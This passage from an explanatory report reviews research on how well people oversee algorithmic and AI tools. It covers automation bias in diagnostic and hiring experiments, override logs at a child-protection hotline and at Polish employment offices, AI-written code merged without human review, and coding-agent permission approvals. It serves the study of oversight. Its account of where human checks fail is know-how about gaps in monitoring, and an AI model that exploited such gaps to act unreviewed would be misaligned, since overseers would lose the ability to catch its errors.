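In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case, decide how often the AI is wrong and choose when each participant sees its output. Employers can seldom do any of this. But most experiments use short sessions and simplified cases, and many use people who do not make such decisions for a living. How far a result applies to a recruiter with 200 applications therefore depends on the experiment's length, cases and participants.

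### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an AI tool stops working properly. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, in four blocks of ten, and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation.

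The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block and none were correct by the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

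| Block | AI correct | Participants correct after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | More than 60%, but less than without the AI |
| 3 | 50% | More than 50%, but less than without the AI |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

The unassisted accuracy comes from the half who answered first. In the first block, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the participants were with its help. In the other three blocks, the participants would have been more accurate unassisted. The AI was always wrong in the last block, and the participants did catch some of its errors, since 58% of their final answers were right. There were only two possible answers, so the 42% that were wrong all matched the AI's recommendation. Some of these would have been wrong anyway, because the participants also made mistakes on their own.

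After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. After the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, average trust in it had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Answering before seeing the recommendation did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The gap is imprecise because each group had 24 people. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 27 percentage points. Across all four blocks, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answering first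 did not help than that it did harm.

The first answers also help explain the failure. Their accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so the later sounds were probably not much harder, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation. But participants became less confident in these answers as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when a supposedly 96% accurate system disagreed with participants, they began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

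An employer could face the same problem if an update made its ranking tool misread CVs. A recruiter who had heard that the tool was highly accurate might abandon good judgements without suspecting a fault. Recording her first judgements might not prevent this, but someone who compared them with her final decisions could see that she was deferring to the tool more often and check it for faults.

The setting differed from a clinic in ways that could make review easier or harder. A physician with a real patient has a medical history, other measurements and the chance to ask questions, but also has less time and other work to do. A real fault may also be subtler or come and go, whereas this AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings. The participants' level of experience made no difference to the results, although only 11 were beyond the resident stage.

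### The power to adjust an estimate

Giving people the power to change a tool's output can make them more willing to use the tool, whether or not they use that power well. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested both willingness to use the tool and how well people used that power. Their 292 participants were in Switzerland, and just over half were students at the technical university ETH Zurich. They predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test, given a profile of nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and the number of friends who were not going to college.

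Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had selected estimates from the two sources that differed by at most two percentiles. One group of 108 people had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them freely.

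Participants who could not make adjustments chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could chose it seven percentage points more often. Participants who could make adjustments were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, but those predictions were slightly worse, missing the student's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. The difference is statistically significant but would hardly matter to any one student.

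More worryingly, Sele and Chugunova found that participants did less to correct the estimates that most needed it. Participants adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors, defined as the least accurate quarter (those at least 26 percentiles off), and 64% of the rest. When they did adjust an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller.

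Participants changed 63% of the estimates they received, even though each estimate was already filled in and they could have submitted it without any effort. This override rate accompanied a small loss of accuracy, although an employer that found such a rate in its logs would probably take it as a sign of careful review.

One likely reason is that participants had only the nine facts the model had already used and no feedback on earlier predictions, so they had no way to identify a student who did much better than the profile suggested. The result is most relevant to reviewers who see the same information as the tool, such as a recruiter who checks a score against the tool's summary. It is weaker evidence about a recruiter who opens the original application and finds a qualification the tool missed. Sele and Chugunova accept that experts might make better adjustments, but add that they might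 also rely less on good advice.

Participants still wanted people involved in important decisions. When asked how often a human should remain in the loop, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average of 75. Letting staff override a tool may therefore increase their support for it and their confidence in the results without making the organisation's decisions more accurate.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

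The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct discrimination, using participants who were closer to real reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. More than half of the participants often used decision-support software at work.

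Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage, where job applicants added up numbers for five minutes and loan applicants received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" model used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

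Participants were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, summarised the finding as overseers largely ignoring the AI's advice.

That summary fits the individual choices but understates the effect on the applicants as a group. Without AI, the professionals favoured women once the researchers had accounted for other characteristics. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also shifted choices against Italians. The professionals who used the generic model made more than 5,700 choices, so a weak influence in one direction could change the overall pattern even though most choices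 were close to a coin toss.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. They found that people overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. These preferences affected choices about equally with the fair model, with the generic model and without AI. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and human review did not cancel out the generic model's bias. In a later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

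The researchers told participants that the generic model could discriminate. A recruiter at work would usually have to discover this herself, and she could not do so from 12 pairs of applicants. But she would know more about each applicant than the six characteristics in the experiment, and her employer might have trained her to look for bias.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. The professionals saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of what was fair. Recruiters whose employer is pleased with a biased tool may therefore be less willing to correct it than volunteers in an experiment. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how decisions had turned out.

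One experiment is not enough to establish how human review affects discrimination in hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study AI in recruitment in Denmark, note that few researchers have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

### Does it help to decide first?

Earlier work on "cognitive forcing" had led Schlicker and colleagues to expect that participants who answered first would do better. A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Doctors have used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people seldom study the explanation behind each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent.

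Their experiment had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some had no AI help. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

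Taken together, the forcing designs reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing its suggestion immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the designs might help an employer's most careful recruiters more than those who skim. A 30-second wait for each of 200 applications also adds up to an hour and 40 minutes, and the recruiter in the hiring case had only an hour for the whole list.

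*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens after a person has made a first judgement. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. For each case, they also saw an assessment that was presented as an AI's but written by the researchers. It agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

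One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, then confirmed or modified that assessment. The other group did these steps in reverse order. The results for the third case, where the AI was wrong, were as follows.

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

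Making people judge before they saw the AI's assessment produced better first judgements, but many participants changed their judgements after seeing it, and the number who were right fell from 49 of 74 to 32. Their remaining advantage of nine percentage points over the other group could easily be due to chance.

An override log would have missed most of this. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, and 58 reached the right answer. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. The log would have recorded 125 overrides, a rate of 83%, although fewer than half of those people had corrected the AI's error. The wrong output had left many people undecided in a case where the statements supported one answer.

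Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. They found that the AI could sway people even when the evidence was fairly plain. Where the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, participants who had not yet seen its assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had seen it put it at 28.

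Other results support having people decide before they see the AI output. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were the most accurate.

Some of the disagreement may come from how much people trusted the AI compared with themselves. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had been told that the AI was 96% accurate. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted reoffending, then saw a computer's prediction and its accuracy, 68%. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may offer more protection when reviewers have reason to think they could be right and the tool wrong. This is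 a guess, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and neither Schlicker and colleagues nor Agudo and colleagues varied the accuracy they told people to expect.

Asking the recruiter for a first view is therefore not enough to make review effective. The employer also has to decide what happens when that view and the output differ. If the recruiter settles the difference alone, she may drop a correct judgement, as many of the participants did. The employer could instead send a sample of these cases to a colleague who has seen neither the first view nor the score. This would not rely on the recruiter to keep her judgement when the output differs from it, but neither experiment tested it.

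### A simulation without people

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also examines the order of presentation, in this case for decisions on welfare eligibility. Four open-source language models acted as the reviewers, and a set of equations tracked how they divided their attention and how their trust changed. The models made 16,070 decisions across 12 runs.

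The models corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors in routine cases when they received its recommendation before making a provisional assessment. The drop ranged from 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points across models. The paper presents these figures as a guide to the direction of the effect, not as estimates of human behaviour.

The simulation results should not count as further evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, because no person took part. Language models do not have managers or appraisals, and the equations for attention and trust are assumptions about how reviewers behave. The simulation is more useful as a source of questions for experiments with people. In one result, greater accuracy on routine cases made the models rely more on the algorithm in unusual cases, but only when they saw its recommendation before deciding. If caseworkers behave the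 same way, improving a tool could weaken their review of the applicants it assesses least accurately.

Testing that would take more than one session, since people need time to get used to a reliable tool. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes its author's own research, in which people came to rely more over time on AI that gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but it raises the possibility that a recruiter who has used the same ranking tool for two years may be less able to spot its mistakes.

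### Having to answer for a decision

Organisations also try to improve review by making someone accountable for it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission.

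In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, however, making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. But the researchers' instructions did not cause that difference, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check. The pilots may also have felt strongly responsible already, leaving less for the experiment to add. Paid reviewers could be more like pilots than students in this respect.

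What people are accountable for also matters. The students who improved were accountable for their performance or accuracy, whereas a reviewer at work may be accountable mainly for disagreeing with the tool. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers who assess benefit claims. One participant said that caseworkers might be under time pressure not to disagree with Avola, and that if they did, they might have to write a report justifying their decision, which quality assurance staff would then check. The participant was raising a concern about working conditions, not reporting a measured effect.

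Two experiments that paid people for good decisions offer some indirect evidence on whether payment improves review. Sele and Chugunova paid up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, and Gaudeul and colleagues paid professionals according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The Swiss participants still made the estimates worse, and the professionals would mostly have earned more by following the AI every time. Neither experiment had an unpaid group for comparison, so payment may have helped somewhat, but it did not give participants a reliable way to tell which outputs were wrong.

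Accountability is therefore more likely to help with errors that a reviewer can find by checking the file. A recruiter who expects questions about a rejection may open the CV and notice that the tool misread a job title. Expecting questions will not help her find an error if the file lacks the information needed to reveal it.

None of these experiments tested record-keeping itself. Schlicker, Agudo and their colleagues made some participants record an answer before seeing the AI, but this also changed the order of their work, so the results do not isolate the effect of keeping a record. Being accountable to a researcher also differs from writing reasons in a file that nobody may read.

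An employer or a benefit office could run a direct test by planting errors in the AI outputs and randomly assigning reviewers to three groups. One group would approve or override with a click, another would give reasons only for overrides, and a third would give reasons for every decision. The organisation would need to count both the planted errors that reviewers caught and the correct outputs they wrongly overrode.

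The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers who only click catch 60% of planted errors, and the organisation wants to detect a rise to 70%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of planted errors needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. The organisation would also have to decide whether to give reviewers extra time to write their reasons. If it did, it could not tell whether writing reasons or having more time had made the difference. If it kept the caseload the same, reviewers would have less time to read each file, as they probably would in ordinary work.

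## What logs from working systems show

Logs of real decisions seldom show whether the AI output was right or whether it changed the result. The records of a child-protection hotline in the United States come closer than most, because a software fault showed staff wrong risk scores while they handled real calls.

### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls that allege child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, the tool uses county records, including past contact with welfare services and the criminal justice system, to estimate two probabilities: that the child will be living away from home after an investigation, and that someone will call the hotline about the child again. It converts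 each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score in the case.

If any child scores 18 or more for removal from the home, the screen also displays a "mandatory" flag. The worker can still close the case without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's consent.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. A family with a long history of contact with welfare services could therefore appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have displayed. The study excluded families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice in those cases, which left 11,802 cases.

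Workers sent 66% of the flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged in error. The difference was larger where the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

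The investigations provide a check on these choices, because a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families in the same score range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

These results show that reviewers do not always defer to an algorithm, but the hotline workers did take the tool into account. After the launch, the overall share of cases they chose to investigate stayed at around 45%, while the share among cases that qualified for a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

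### Why the fault worked as an experiment

When a tool works properly, it is hard to tell from a log whether workers copy its scores or judge each call for themselves. A fault in one county's tool for scoring reports of child abuse changed the scores workers saw but left the calls, the families and the county's records unchanged. The effect was much the same as planting errors deliberately, which would have been unethical in this setting.

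The fault did not affect cases at random, so this was not a true experiment. In a fuller 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova predicted the size of each error from the other facts in the case substantially better than by guessing. That is unsurprising, since a false zero makes no difference to a family whose true figure is zero. Families with underestimated scores may therefore have been at greater risk than other families with the same corrected score, and workers may have investigated them more often for that reason. The comparison is good evidence that workers did not follow the screen blindly, but a less reliable measure of how well they spotted errors.

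The 2022 version uses a different sample of 10,946 cases from after the launch. The tool should have displayed a flag in 2,849 of them but did not in 1,958 (69%). Workers chose to investigate the cases with missing flags about as often as the correctly flagged ones. Most of the cases with missing flags still had a fairly high score on the screen, so workers had some warning.

The opposite error was much rarer, with 41 wrongly flagged cases. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these than similar unflagged cases, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. Neither result met the 1% significance level that Fogliato and colleagues had set. They take this pattern as a hint that needing a supervisor's consent led workers to carry out investigations they would otherwise have avoided.

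There is therefore strong evidence that hotline workers caught risks the tool had missed, but weaker evidence that they resisted its false alarms. In the 2020 sample, 57% of the wrong flags still led to an investigation, which can distress a family that did nothing wrong. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, so this figure doesn't measure how often workers deferred to the tool.

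Both versions analyse the final decision in each flagged case, not what the worker first proposed. If a worker asked to close a case and her supervisor refused, the result would count as agreement with the tool. Workers could therefore have disagreed with the tool in more than the 34% of flagged cases that they closed.

### What the hotline workers had to go on

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons for the workers' success, based partly on conversations with county staff. Workers heard the allegations and could open the county's records, which held the correct information even when the tool was reading zeros. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The screen also showed a score without explaining it. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

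Nobody tested these reasons separately. The first fits the Swiss experiment on maths test predictions, in which participants had no information that the model lacked. The second may matter more over time, because an employer that has used a ranking tool for ten years will have few recruiters who ever worked without one.

The workers' discretion also affected which families the county investigated. After the launch, they chose to investigate 62% of cases involving a Black child and 53% of the others. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated the same number of cases purely by displayed score, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of nine. The gap was already nine points before the tool was introduced, so the workers kept the tool from widening it but did not remove it.

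### The Polish profiling system

Poland's public employment offices had a far lower override rate. A trainer there warned staff that the ministry would check any correction. From 2014, the offices used a 24-question form to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software filled in eight answers from existing data such as age and education. A counsellor asked the other questions in an interview and chose each answer from a fixed list. About a third of people fell into the third profile, and most of them received no support from the offices' programmes.

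Counsellors changed the computed profile in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many evidently knew how to override the system and were occasionally willing to do so.

The procedure was one deterrent to changing the system's output. Counsellors had to type a justification, and the screen showed a green warning that the system registered every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, whose author also co-wrote an earlier report on the system, gives lack of time as the main reason counsellors left outputs unchanged. It adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

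The interview times make that plausible. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, more than two-thirds took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. One office handled 60 to 70 people a day soon after the launch. That office would have changed about two profiles a week at the national override rate.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm, so the low rate does not mean they thought the profiles were right. In an official evaluation, 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch.

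Counsellors could influence the result when they entered the answers, and a counsellor who chose answers with a particular profile in mind had no need to override it afterwards. The algorithm therefore did not necessarily decide 99.42% of cases by itself. For example, the question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but none covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was the lack of an address. Others chose health restrictions if the person seemed to have them, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

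An override log records that kind of influence as agreement. To detect it, the employment offices would have needed to record what the person said, the answer the counsellor selected, and any changes she made before submitting the form. The offices also lacked a useful source of information about mistakes, because people could not appeal against their profile. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, recommended giving them a right to appeal.

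The national rate also hides differences between offices. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others its result was only one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all affected how staff oversaw it. The government decided to scrap profiling by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have defined the data used for profiling.

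The override rates in Poland (0.58%) and at the hotline (34%) are hard to compare directly because the hotline figure covers only flagged cases, while the Polish figure covers every profile. In both systems, disagreeing with the tool took more work than agreeing, yet the hotline workers often disagreed. Reviewers can still override a tool often, despite the extra work, if they have better information than the tool and enough time to use it.

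### Judges who depart from a risk score

Which defendants benefit when judges override risk scores can matter more than how often judges do so. Fogliato and colleagues summarise Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that the racial gap in incarceration widened after courts began to use risk scores. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

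An overall override rate would hide the second of these patterns. Suppose judges reject 10% of lenient recommendations for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants, with equal numbers of each. The overall rate would be 20%, and reviewers could see the difference only if the log also recorded the direction of each override and the defendant's race.

The wider gap shows that departures from a tool can increase inequality, whereas at the hotline they limited it. The gap does not by itself show that the judges' overrides were mistaken. To establish that, researchers would need to know whether defendants missed hearings or committed new offences, and the selective labels problem applies here too.

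Another study in the same summary, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), more closely resembles the hotline research. It examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to become more lenient when an error made the recommendation too light, but tended to discount the recommendation when an error made it too harsh. An average across both kinds of error would have made judges look moderately independent and hidden the fact that they were more independent when the recommendation was too harsh.

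The hotline workers were also better at resisting scores that were wrongly low than scores that were wrongly high. This may be because they have more to fear from missing a child in danger than from starting an unnecessary investigation. A recruiter may have the opposite incentive, because her manager will notice a bad hire but will probably never hear about a good applicant she rejected.

### Code that no colleague reviewed

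Software development produces some of the fullest records of how people review current AI outputs. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main code. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it with another pull request. The code-hosting platform records who took each step and when.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. It counted a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI use. The review rate for pull requests without these signs held steady at about 80%. The rate for those with them was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

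That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. The review rate was lowest among people who run fleets of AI agents, where it fell below 30%. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of the difference comes from who they are or what they work on. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, the quarterly median fell only to 40%.

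The same analysis found that people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time. This suggests they paid less attention to each line, although a clean change may need few comments.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company before and after an "enterprise 2x mandate". Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times their earlier level. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. According to the paper, the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers, who did not review any faster.

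Before the change, 89 of every 100 pull requests had a human review and 11 did not. If the later figures all describe the same period, a rough calculation gives 180 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it, of which about 122 had a human review and 58 did not. People were therefore reviewing over a third more pull requests than before, but the number without a human review was about five times as high.

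### Do stable revert rates show that review held up?

Code quality did not appear to suffer. The company merged almost the same share of pull requests as before. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose faster, so reverts fell by about a fifth as a share of all pull requests.

The merge rate is weak evidence, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* warns that it is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. AI-authored pull requests merged at the same rate as others even though they changed about 56% more lines. Either good code or easier review could explain this.

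Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but they capture only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. A security hole can go unnoticed for months. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change, and may have to if other code already depends on the faulty one. AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't show how often AI-written code was itself reverted.

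Even with a perfect measure of faults, the company would not know why they had not increased. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may have caught little in the first place. The company could find out more by comparing faults in changes that people did and did not review. Teams probably send their riskiest changes to a person, so for a fair comparison the company would have to pick ordinary changes at random for human review.

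The remaining human review appears to have been substantive. After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge. The bigger problem at this company seems to have been that much of the AI code never reached human reviewers, rather than that they approved it without reading it.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, but that requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. It suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. If so, the faster merges need not be careless. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review.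 Requests from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

### Approving an agent's individual actions

Coding agents may also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or deleting a file. The share of requests that a user approves is even harder to interpret than an agreement rate, because many agents let users allow whole types of action in advance.

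Suppose a new user receives 100 requests and approves 95. A few months later, she has told the agent to carry out routine actions without asking, so she receives only 20 requests and approves 16. She now reviews a fifth as many actions, so the fall in her approval rate from 95% to 80% does not show that she has become stricter. Reviewing fewer actions may be sensible if the routine ones are harmless, but the approval rate cannot show whether they are. A company that publishes approval rates should also state how many actions went ahead without a request, and how both figures change as users gain experience.

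### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate has at least four possible explanations. The tool may be accurate, the reviewer may defer to it, disagreeing may be too burdensome, or, as in the Polish case, the reviewer may arrange the inputs so that she has nothing to override. The log of final decisions looks the same under all four explanations, as it did for the two reviewers who each overrode 100 of 1,000 outputs.

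Recording a reviewer's first view would identify many of the cases in which the output changed her mind. But it would not show whether she deferred to the output or accepted it to avoid the effort of overriding it. A counsellor who wanted the second profile for someone and then accepted the third may have come to trust the computer, or may have had no time to write a justification. To distinguish these, the organisation needs one more field to record what she thinks after she has seen the output but before she starts the override procedure.

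| Explanation | First view | View after seeing the output | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate and the reviewer judges well | Usually matches the output | Matches | Matches |
| The reviewer defers | Often differs | Matches | Matches |
| An override costs too much | Often differs | Often differs | Matches |
| The reviewer arranged the inputs | Usually matches | Matches | Matches |

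The first and last rows look alike, so the organisation would also need a history of changes to the inputs to tell them apart. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the tool would appear in the first row, and only an independent check of some cases could reveal those mistakes.

The extra field could be a single click, with no reasons required. If the Polish counsellors had used it to record disagreement in 10% of cases while still changing only 0.58% of profiles, the ministry would have known that about 94% of their disagreements never became overrides. At the hotline, it would have shown how often workers wanted to close a flagged case but either did not ask their supervisor or were refused. But the field would be of little use if reviewers expected their managers to hold the answers against them. Counsellors who feared that the ministry would check every correction would have had the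 same reason to click "agree" as to leave the profile unchanged.

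## Surveys and official audits of stated and actual review

Many laws and policies let government agencies use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 such documents from around the world and compared them with research on whether people can perform the oversight they require. The documents were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare.

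### An untested assumption

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that people must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume, without evidence, that a person can oversee an algorithm effectively.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because an agency can add a nominal human approval. They also don't cover many of the most disputed systems, such as risk scores for judges, where a person already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often do not. London police who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations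 to release defendants, which increased detention.

The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely, but they generally expect the reviewer to be free to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to weigh all the relevant information. Judges are already free to disagree. As for understanding, Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more. He also notes that people still rely too much on automated systems after being trained and explicitly told to verify the results.

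Green also objects that a safeguard that does not work can make a flawed tool look acceptable. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but answered public concern by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that makes both claims can take credit for the tool's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

Green would therefore require agencies to justify any high-stakes use of an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for what is at stake. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need experimental evidence that they could do so and that decisions would improve. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because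 that is quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. He bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

### Who would notice the unusual case?

The best reply to Green is that the reviewer may be the only person in the process who can notice an unusual case. A caseworker who meets a claimant can take homelessness into account even if the benefit algorithm has no field for it. The child-protection hotline is evidence for this, since workers there investigated many families whose risk scores were wrongly low.

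A test of average accuracy could also undervalue such a reviewer. Suppose her changes add ten small, easily corrected errors to 1,000 routine decisions but prevent two decisions that would have left families without income for months. An agency that only counted errors would conclude that it should remove her.

Green acknowledges the hotline result and does not propose letting algorithms run alone as the general answer. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would leave the decision to people alone. The reply is stronger for decisions that need little discretion and have a reliable algorithm, which he would allow to be mainly or wholly automated. Unusual cases can occur among these too, and the agency may not know about them when it classifies the decision.

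Unusual cases are also hard to test for. If one case in 500 is unusual, a trial of 1,000 will contain about two, too few to show whether reviewers notice them. The agency could add more, but only of kinds it had already thought of. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable. The agency should report how reviewers handle unusual cases separately from their average accuracy, and not treat a trial with almost no such cases as proof that it can do without a reviewer.

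### What managers say about review

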